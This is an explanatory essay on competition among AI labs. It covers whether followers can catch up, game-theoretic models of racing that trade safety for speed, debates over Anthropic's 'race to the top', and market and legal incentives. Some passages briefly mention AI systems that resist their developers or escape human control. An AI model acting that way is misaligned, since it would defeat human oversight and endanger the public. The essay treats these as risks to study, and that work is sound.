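A smaller lab could try to invent better methods than the leader. A shortage of chips forces its researchers to be economical, and it can more easily try a risky idea because a failed run costs it less. DeepSeek has produced several well-regarded techniques this way. But testing an idea properly takes compute, and some of the best ideas, including the transformer, save more compute at large scale than at small scale. Google and OpenAI, which were not short of chips, produced the transformer, much of the work on scaling and the first reasoning model. Epoch AI expects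 the larger lab to gain more from invention, if anything.

Copying works in both directions. A leader reads the follower's papers and can examine its open-weight models, and researchers move from small labs to large ones too. Copying also takes time. Even if the follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it might need three months to train a new model, and the leader would make further progress in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need.

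Distillation favours the follower much more clearly, since the leader has no stronger outside model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it. The leader can keep its best model for its own staff or selected customers, which leaves followers with a weaker model to distil.

Taking the three routes together, Epoch AI concludes that a tenfold gap in compute is probably too large to make up. It admits that the evidence is limited and that another breakthrough as big as reasoning models could change that conclusion.

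However, a follower that never catches up may still be only months behind. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses an estimate that better algorithms make the same amount of compute 2.8 times as useful each year. Suppose all labs share this progress and both the leader and the follower triple their compute each year. The follower's effective compute then grows 8.4 times a year, so a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level in about 13 months. If distillation makes the follower's compute three times as effective, that falls to about seven months. This rough calculation shows how Epoch AI can be right about compute while followers stay close behind.

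### Falling returns to scale

Gundlach and colleagues go further and argue that cheap models will approach the performance of the best even if nobody leaks anything except general progress in chips and algorithms. Their argument rests on a scaling law, an equation fitted to past training runs that predicts a model's loss L from its training compute C:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above 1.7 by about 30%, so the first tenfold increase removes much more than the fifth.

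Two hypothetical developers each start with $1,000 of compute. The "meek" one spends $1,000 on every model it trains. Chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and algorithms by a factor of 2.8, so its effective compute grows nearly fourfold each year. The frontier developer gets the same improvements and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. Putting these rates into the equation gives the following gaps.

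| Year | Frontier developer's budget per model | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

On these figures, the gap is widest after a little over three years, though Murray, in *The rise of smaller 'meek models' could democratize AI systems*, puts the peak at about five years. After that, the frontier developer can reduce its loss only slightly, while the low-budget developer is still making large gains. No company could spend the sum in the last row, but Gundlach and colleagues find that the result barely changes if spending growth stalls. Lynch, one of Gundlach's two co-authors, calls scale "a short-term strategy".

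Under the same equations, the lead measured in time grows every year, even as the difference in loss shrinks. In year 10, the meek developer's model is only as good as the frontier model of year 5, and the developer doesn't match the frontier model of year 10 until year 19.

The real data only partly fit the theory. Gundlach and colleagues found that models at a fixed low price had rapidly caught up with the best on a general benchmark. When they held model size fixed instead, the gap looked constant or even growing, and they call those data inconclusive. They are also unsure whether the theory holds for models that learn from reinforcement learning or from data they generate themselves, because such models can go beyond imitating human text. This year's faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss may also count against the theory. If it comes from better algorithms that OpenAI keeps secret,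 a large part of the progress is not shared.

### Which measure matters

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include all three from the earlier paper, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures ability. It calls a measure "meek" if the gap between cheap and expensive models eventually shrinks to nothing, and "mighty" if some gap always remains. Any measure with a ceiling, such as a score out of 100, is meek, because the best model can improve little once it nears the ceiling and the others eventually catch up. A measure without a ceiling is meek only if it rises extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

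Both kinds of measure can apply to the same skill. Suppose an AI agent carries out a task in steps, and one mistake ruins the task. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. Raising that accuracy by less than one percentage point, to 99.9%, gives it the same chance of finishing a task ten times as long. A software engineer who checks the work every few hours may hardly notice the difference, but one who wants to hand over a month-long project will pay a great deal for the more accurate agent.

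In chess, the benefit of more computing power depends on the opponent. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so someone who only wants to beat humans gains nothing from a supercomputer, but someone who wants to beat other chess programs may still need one.

So a rich lab's spending protects it only where customers keep paying for ability that has no ceiling. Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to take over some kinds of work and a few wealthy developers to dominate others. They accept that secret algorithms could slow the followers, but as long as some progress is shared, the gap on a meek measure still closes eventually. Their framework also leaves out contests in which only rank counts. If a contract goes to whichever model scores highest, the frontier developer can keep winning it even when the runner-up is almost as good.

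## The view that competition makes labs hurry and neglect safety

When only a lab's rank matters, a few weeks can decide who wins, and a lab can save that time by testing its model less. Many people who study AI risk expect competition to push labs to test less even when their leaders would rather not. Their argument is about incentives and doesn't assume that anyone at a lab has bad intentions.

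### The argument, premise by premise

The argument starts from how much a lab stands to gain by being first. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that being months behind on AGI "could mean being permanently left behind", and a lab that believes this will give up a lot to move slightly faster.

Safety work takes time and compute that a lab could spend on its next model. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the chance that an AGI will be safe after τ years of safety research as 1 − exp(−λτ), where λ is the rate at which researchers learn. If λ is 1, half a year of research gives a 39% chance, one year 63% and two years 86%. Each extra month of research raises the chance, but by less than the month before.

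A disaster would hurt everyone, not only the lab that caused it. Suppose a shortcut is worth $1 billion to a lab and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would cost the lab $100 billion and everyone else $10 trillion. The lab's own expected loss is only $100 million, so it takes the shortcut, even though the total expected loss is $10.1 billion. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders, such as the harm from factory smoke, an externality.

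If every lab reasons this way, they all go faster than they would if they decided together. They could all slow down by the same amount and finish in the same order with less risk. But a lab that slows down alone falls behind, and the others may cause the disaster anyway.

### How much safety a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety teams would choose in a race to build the first AGI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins the race. Its AGI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

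Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level just below s − D. The rival then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − D. If it stays behind instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the rival's expected payoff is s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when

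s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

In a simple model of the race, the leader can choose a safety level of up to D/e, capped at 1, where D is its lead in capability and e is how strongly each team objects to the other winning. If the leader is more careful than that, the rival will take the extra risk needed to overtake it.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader can set safety no higher than 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 without giving the rival a reason to overtake it, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the rival could overtake it with safety of just under 0.4. The rival's expected payoff would then be about 0.4, compared with 0.3 for staying behind.

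If the lead stays the same and enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can choose safety of 0.2/0.2 = 1 and still win, so the risk disappears. The rival would have to lower its own safety to 0.8 to get ahead, and it can already expect a payoff of 0.8 by letting the leader win.

The lead here is a fraction of what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If dropping them would save a lab ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months.

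In the model, two labs that are exactly level both take no precautions, so disaster is certain, however little they mind losing. Each keeps cutting safety to get ahead of the other, just as two shops selling the same product keep undercutting each other until neither makes a profit. This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so that a small cut in safety improves a lab's chances without guaranteeing victory.

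In their version, a number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If two labs are level and know it, each chooses safety of 2/(m × e), again up to a maximum of 1. Suppose m is 10, which means that a lab with an advantage of 0.1 wins 73% of the time. Each lab then chooses safety of 0.4 if enmity (e) is 0.5, and full safety if it is 0.2. As luck matters less, m rises and safety falls towards zero. The model therefore implies that a race is less dangerous when promising ideas can fail for no obvious reason than when labs are scaling up a known method.

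### More rivals, more enmity and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when teams' capabilities are set by chance, in three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when capability varies between 0 and 2. With that range, the strongest possible team leads the weakest by twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

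| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, because the runner-up in a crowded field is likely to be close behind the leader. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. If capability varies between 0 and 5 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

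More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a team that discovers a close rival has a strong reason to cut its precautions. Risk usually rises further when teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, but it can fall when capability and enmity are both low. For example, with two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capability between 0 and 0.5, it falls from 78% to 67%.

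Openness looks better when luck also affects who wins the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of the labs' positions is safer than private knowledge unless small advantages are very decisive, because labs that learn they are far apart compete less. They give the example of Albert Einstein, who urged the American government to look into atomic weapons and later said he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

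A bigger lead may not bring more safety if the rivals are very hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe, and finds that a moderately hostile follower holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the same line of work found that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high. A desperate follower can then cause a disaster even if the leader is cautious. Armstrong and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster.

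### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Labs have a limited supply of chips and researchers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) build their model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* around this constraint. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of what they call "doom" but delays AGI.

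They find that when an industry's total resources are fixed, dividing them among more firms shifts more of them into speed. A much simpler model than theirs shows why. Suppose a lab's chance of winning equals its share of all spending on speed, and the chance that its AGI is safe equals the fraction of its budget spent on safety. The lab gets nothing if it loses or if there is a disaster.

In this example, the risk of disaster equals the fraction of their budgets that labs spend on speed. A lab with no rival spends everything on safety. Two equal labs each spend a third of their budgets on speed, three spend 40%, and five spend 44%. The fraction rises with more labs because a lab that does a fifth of the industry's speed work has more to gain by adding to it than a lab that does half. If the two labs could agree to spend only 10% on speed, each would still win half the time, and the risk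 would fall from 33% to 10%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm that reaches AGI can expect to gain only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms keep racing even though winning has a negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, quotes Dziuda as explaining that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

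Suppose, for illustration, that a safe AGI is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to the losers, a disaster is worth −4 to every firm, and the chance of disaster is 30%. The winner's expected payoff is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, while a firm that lets a rival get there first can expect −1.2. Each firm therefore does better by racing, although all of them would prefer that nobody built AGI.

More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they can raise or lower the risk of doom. When there are few firms, each has enough to gain from a safe AGI that it can use extra chips to increase both safety and speed, and the risk falls. When the number of firms is above a critical level, the risk rises. A limit on compute could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few labs, and Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain. Whether today's industry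 is above the critical level is hard to tell, because the answer depends on how much labs value winning and how much they fear a disaster.

The model could also explain why some AI executives warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Bueno de Mesquita says that executives need not be acting for the public good when they ask for regulation, because a rule that binds every firm also frees each one from the pressure to keep up.

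### Which game the race resembles

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate this view, which they reject, with payoffs like these for one side:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
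| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

If one side holds back, the other gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back too. If one side races, the other gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Both sides therefore race and end up with 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of the field, argued in a 2023 essay for TIME that the AI itself may win the race between labs. She compared the labs to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Someone who sprints may drown along with everyone else, so going slowly could be the best choice even for a selfish person. Her later post *AI as a Trojan horse race* adds that the fact that labs are racing is not evidence that racing is in their interest, since they may be making a mistake.

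*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, assigns numbers to this objection. If neither side builds superhuman AI, both get 0. If one side wins with a safe AI, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If the winner loses control of its AI, both sides lose a larger amount, for example 9. When both build, each has an even chance of winning, so each side's payoffs depend on the chance that the winner loses control.

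| Chance of losing control | Both pause | Build alone | Both build | Pause while rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 | −1.4 |
| 20% | 0 | −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 |

At a 5% risk of losing control, building is better whatever the rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, a side that expects its rival to pause should pause too. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag if they cooperate but will each settle for a rabbit if they don't trust one another. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at a 10% risk if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and at 1% if it is 99 times as bad. In a stag hunt, an agreement to pause needs reassurance more than punishment, because neither side wants to break it as long as it trusts the other to keep it.

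The crossover depends on how good winning would be. One commenter on the essay objected that a leader who hoped AI would cure ageing might see victory as the difference between dying and living almost forever. If winning were as good as losing control was bad, the game would remain a prisoner's dilemma until the risk of losing control reached 50%.

Tan gives a different reply for the case where a rival is already racing. In the table, if the rival builds, the lab does better by building than by pausing at both levels of risk. The expected loss from a disaster is the same whether the lab leads or follows, so it does not affect the comparison.

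Suppose it costs $100 billion to deploy an AGI that has an 80% chance of being safe, the follower gets nothing, and a disaster would cost each lab $5 trillion. A lab would rather lead than follow if a safe AGI is worth more than $125 billion, since 80% of that covers the cost of deployment. But it can expect an overall gain only if the AGI is worth more than about $1.4 trillion. Between those values, which Tan calls the suicide region, the lab deploys even though it expects an overall loss. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the upper limit rises to about $2.6 trillion and the lower one stays the same, so a worse disaster widens the region without making labs less willing to deploy.

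Tan's reasoning holds only if the rival will deploy. Tan compares deploying now with a rival deploying an equally safe system now, and leaves out the option in which both wait and learn more. Tan accepts this, and treats a rival's acceleration as the default once a race is under way. The disagreement with the stag-hunt essay is therefore mostly about whether labs can still change each other's plans. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and slowing down can both be stable at intermediate levels of risk.

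Distrust gives labs more reason to hurry. If a lab thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, then in the $5 trillion example going first is worth another $500 billion to it. That is more than the cost of deployment, so the lab would deploy even if AGI earned it nothing. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most worried about AI can have the strongest reason to hurry. Two rivals can both have this incentive, because each can believe that the other is the careless one.

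Different games fit different stages of the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are nearly level and the feared loss is moderate, both race. As the feared loss grows, each may pause if it trusts the other to do the same, and then may pause whatever the other does. Between these cases, a leader may pause while a follower that sees a chance to overtake keeps going. In the model, a smaller prize for the winner makes a joint pause easier. The research institute RAND modelled the same choice and was more pessimistic, suggesting that the incentives would continue to favour acceleration.

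If the risk is low enough, there may be no dilemma. In the game designed for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always skip precautions, and whose risk of losing everything stays below about 13%, do better than two who always take them.

Armstrong and colleagues don't let teams refuse to build, so their model describes only a race already under way, but it can still use the essay's values. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and a disaster −9, the drop from winning to losing is a fifth of the drop from winning to disaster, which gives an enmity of 0.2. A leader with an advantage of 0.2 can then choose full safety, as in the second worked case. A real fear of disaster therefore helps a great deal when one lab is clearly ahead, but not when two labs are exactly level, unless luck affects the outcome.

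### Whether safety work slows a lab down

In all these models, a lab has to give up speed to be safer, but customers also want some kinds of safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that, for many kinds of accident, fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in safety.

Such demand would change the result of the race model. Suppose customers refused to buy any system with a safety level below 0.6. In the example with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the rival could no longer win by going below 0.6, so the leader could raise its own safety level from 0.4 to about 0.8. A minimum standard that the rival has to meet therefore lets the leader be more careful than the standard requires.

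However, customers notice some failures much more than others. They soon find out if an agent deletes their files, but they can't easily tell whether it would help someone make a weapon, or whether a much stronger successor would resist its developers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that labs neglect research on these rare catastrophes even while they invest in everyday reliability, and points to reports of leading firms rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. If that is right, the market gives labs much more reason to prevent ordinary accidents than to prevent the disasters that the race models are about.

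Another argument is that faster progress helps safety research directly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, though they reject the case for racing. Researchers learn more about how to control very capable systems from strong models than from weak ones, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability to work on alignment.

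This is a good reason to want access to the best models, but a weaker reason to hurry from one to the next. A team that gets a new model every two months has less time to study each one than a team that gets one every year. Automated research would make up for the lost time only if it sped up safety work at least as much as everything else, and labs would still have to give safety work the compute.

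### Whether the first lab wins the prize

The argument is also weaker if coming second isn't so bad. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first developer of AGI could dominate everyone else. If it couldn't, the others might eventually catch up, and labs would have much less reason to fear losing the race. Today's market gives this some support, since it has room for more than one large lab.

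In Tan's model, a lab has less reason to race when the follower also receives part of the value of a safe AGI. If the follower received 40%, the lab in the example would prefer to lead only if that value exceeded $625 billion, compared with $125 billion when the winner takes everything. If the two labs shared the value equally, neither would have any reason to pay to go first. To reduce the pressure to race, Tan suggests agreements to share the winnings and making developers liable for damage.

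But a lab acts on the prize it expects, which may be very different from the one it gets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* assumes that the leading firms are basically rational and believe the winner of the race will more or less decide the fate of humanity. A lab that believes this will hurry even if the first AGI turns out to be an ordinary product with several competitors. Ordinary competition for customers and investors can also make saving a few weeks valuable long before AGI exists.

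If a leader's advances soon leak to its rivals, winning becomes less valuable, which lowers enmity, but the follower also gets closer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety depends on the ratio of its lead to enmity. Suppose leaks cut the lead from 0.2 to 0.02 and enmity from 0.5 to 0.2. The leader's safety then falls from 0.4 to 0.1. To keep it at 0.4, enmity would have to fall tenfold as well, to 0.05.

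## The view that competition, or a careful leader, can make AI safer

Even in the race models, a lab that is far enough ahead can be careful without losing the race. Some people therefore want a safety-minded lab to lead and expect other labs to copy it. Others rely on customers and courts to punish careless labs, or think several strong labs are safer than one because they can restrain each other.

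### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls his company's strategy a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes it as showing that a lab can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety. Once one lab sells a strong model with a new safeguard, its rivals can hardly call the safeguard impractical, and a government can require them all to adopt it.

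Amodei says this works only if the careful lab is at the frontier. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October post in which Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had lost Anthropic business but made AI safer. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February but let only a small group of cyber-defence partners use them until June, while it built stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei thinks this probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

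The delay is an example of using a lead to improve safety, as the leader does in the race model. But leads are temporary, and in October, about eight months after it first had Mythos, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could exploit software flaws nearly as well as Mythos.

CA23 (2026) argues in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. CA23 criticizes this plan and expects the lead to be less than a month. Amodei writes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If a year of safety research gives a 63% chance of a safe AGI, as in the earlier example from Tan's model, one month gives only 8%. A lead that short would let a lab finish its tests or fix a known flaw, but not do the research Amodei has in mind. He now wants all the labs to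 slow down, which goes well beyond hoping they will copy a careful one.

If the race to the top works, rivals should adopt a careful lab's practices before any law requires it, and should keep them when competition gets harder. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers, found mixed results. OpenAI took the lead in risk assessment by running a broader set of tests and using more varied outside testers, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth overall. But xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all failed. Rankings also can't show whether a lab that improved was copying another.

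Labs can also follow each other towards looser rules. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes a cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, which then gives labs a reason to loosen their commitments further.

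### Labs founded to be safer

OpenAI was founded partly in response to Google. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The messages became public in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and appear in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

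The two men founded OpenAI at the end of that year. In February 2016 Musk wrote to another co-founder, Greg Brockman, that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy", according to The Decoder.

Anthropic began in a similar way in 2021. *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), by the economists Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, notes that Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and were dissatisfied with how it handled safety. Amodei writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He writes that Anthropic looked for a middle way.

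One objection is that each of these labs added another competitor, and even a careful newcomer can make things worse. Suppose two labs are equally likely to build the first AGI, and either would run a 20% risk of disaster. A third lab joins with an equal chance of winning but runs only a 10% risk. If the first two carry on as before, the overall risk falls to about 17%. If the competition makes them hurry and raises their risk to 25%, the overall risk returns to 20%, and any further haste makes it higher than it was before the third lab joined.

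The labs reply that others would build AI anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. A developer decides which safeguards to put on a model, how carefully to train it, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong.

Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that this is enough. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he says he isn't sure what someone should do if they could build a dangerous technology more safely than their competitors. But he argues that anyone who takes on that job also has a duty to do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

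### The critics of 2026

In an open letter on 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He accepts that people inside a lab have far more information and resources than the public, but he thinks safety work there is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the labs' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says each American lab believes it must win the race because only it will use AI morally, and he rejects that belief.

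Bengio has a stake in his advice because he is recruiting for LawZero, his non-profit AI lab, which recently won commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. Whether the advice would help depends on what happens after people leave. If a lab replaces them with less careful researchers and releases its models on the same dates, the models become less safe. If the lab can't replace them and has to delay, or if the people who leave do more good elsewhere, the advice may be sound. Benton (2026), who is moving to the evaluation group METR, writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety.

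On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026) that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports further charges from the Center, including that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and dropped a promise to pause alone if necessary.

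The next day Anthropic sold shares to the public, raising more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By 24 November the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The signatures therefore show wide distrust of Anthropic rather than agreement that labs should slow down.

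In his October post, Amodei had already answered similar criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. He said he was proud of Anthropic's record and stood by it, but conceded that the company could have handled some of Calvin's points better. He and his critics agree that racing is dangerous, but disagree about whether having Anthropic at the front makes the other labs more careful or just faster.

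The value of a careful leader also depends on how hard the safety problems are. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Anthropic is a great asset if solving them mainly takes operational excellence and real concern for safety. If they require much more than that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone", and having a better lab in front would not be enough.

### Customers, insurers and courts

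According to the market argument, financial pressure can make labs safer even if none of them has good intentions. Customers want reliable products and can switch to a competitor if a lab lets them down. Insurers can charge a careless lab more, and courts can make it pay for the damage it causes.

Suppose a serious failure would cost a lab $3 billion in lost sales, and an extra round of testing would cut the chance of one from 15% to 5%. The testing would save $300 million on average, so a lab that cares only about profit should be willing to pay up to that much for it. A failure costs more when customers can easily switch to a rival, so a monopolist would have less reason to pay for the test.

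Being careful wins a developer much less business when the harm would fall on people other than its customers, and it can even lose the developer business. According to Amodei, rivals sometimes use the strictness of Anthropic's biological safeguards as a selling point for their own products.

A lab can also gain a reputation for safety that its practices don't justify. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says Anthropic marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". In the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she argues that the company worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. If she is right, this weakens the market argument, because customers notice ordinary errors first.

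If customers and courts are what make labs safer, a lab should lose sales or pay damages soon after a serious failure, and labs should improve fastest on the failures that buyers can see. AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks, so courts will soon have more chances to act.

### When rivals rush and when they wait

Choi and colleagues model how competition changes when firms release an AI product. Two firms each have a product that may have a dangerous flaw. Each can release it now or test it for the first of two periods, although the tests may miss the flaw. Releasing a product shows whether it is safe, and if it isn't, the firm can withdraw it. A firm that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives. If the two firms use similar methods, their products are likely to share flaws.

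Two hypothetical cases have opposite outcomes. In both, a safe product earns $10 billion per period, a flawed one costs $10 billion in damages, and the firms' products are either both safe or both flawed. If both firms sell, they split the profits or damages equally.

| | Firms rush | Firms wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw | 55% | 60% |
| Share of flaws that tests catch | 100% | 75% |
| Market share the first firm keeps | 80% | 60% |
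| **One firm's expected profit if:** | | |
| both release now | $1.75 billion | $1.0 billion |
| it releases and its rival waits | $2.6 billion | $0.4 billion |
| it waits and its rival releases | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| both wait | $2.25 billion | $0.7 billion |

In the first case, releasing an untested product loses $1 billion on average in the first period. But there is a 45% chance that the product is safe, in which case going first wins an extra 30% of the later market, worth $3 billion. That adds $1.35 billion on average, more than the expected loss. Each firm therefore releases at once whatever its rival does, and the result is a race to the bottom in which both earn less than if they had both waited.

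In the second case, each firm would rather let the other take the risk. If the rival's product causes no disaster, the firm knows its own is safe too, and it loses little by releasing later. Both firms therefore wait, although each would earn more if both released. If tests caught only 65% of flaws, waiting would be worth less than $0.3 billion to each firm if both did it. One firm would then release first, which would be worth $0.4 billion to it, and the other would wait and learn from the result.

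Firms tend to rush when going first wins a large and lasting share of the market and their tests are good enough that they would learn little from a rival's experience. They tend to wait when going first wins less, a flaw is more likely, and they can learn something from a rival's experience that their own tests can't show. Similar technology usually makes whichever problem is present worse, because it makes a rival's release more informative and also makes it more likely that both firms will end up competing with safe products.

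In the cases in between, the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do. If the first firm to release kept 70% of the market in the first example, neither would want to release alone, but each would want to release if it expected the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". The firms could avoid it just by trusting each other to wait.

Waiting in the second example hurts the firms' profits, but it may be good for everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if a flaw could cause a very large disaster, society does best when neither firm releases early, as long as later results don't count for much more than earlier ones. In that case, a firm's wish to let its rival go first can protect the public.

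Courts can also change the outcome by awarding higher damages. In the first example, raising damages from $10 billion to $15 billion makes both firms wait. However, a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. And damages high enough to make a monopolist choose the right date may not stop two rivals from rushing. Choi and colleagues therefore suggest policies that make it less valuable to be first, such as support for open-weight models. Where those fall short, they suggest direct regulation.

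The model leaves out how much each firm spends on making its product safe and assumes that withdrawing a flawed product stops the harm. A lab can withdraw a chatbot but can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. If the first disaster is irreversible, the rival's chance to learn from it is worth very little.

### Several strong labs instead of one

Some people worry less about an accident than about what a lab would do with an AI that nobody else could match. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk that the organisation's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, but they objected that the company structure under discussion could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk broke off the discussions the same day and later started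 xAI.

When there are several strong labs, a government or business that distrusts one can use another, and researchers can compare the labs' models and safety claims. Mistral made a related point in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026), where it defended its open-weight models and warned against "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, likewise described the danger as a company "that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

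Using different models can also limit the damage from a flaw in one of them. If hospitals and banks all depend on the same model, a single fault can disrupt them together. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, both fail on 1% of days, and one can usually stand in for the other. If they share every flaw, both fail on 10% of days, and the second model is useless as a backup. The benefit depends on labs building their models differently, and Choi and colleagues note that today's leading models tend to use similar methods.

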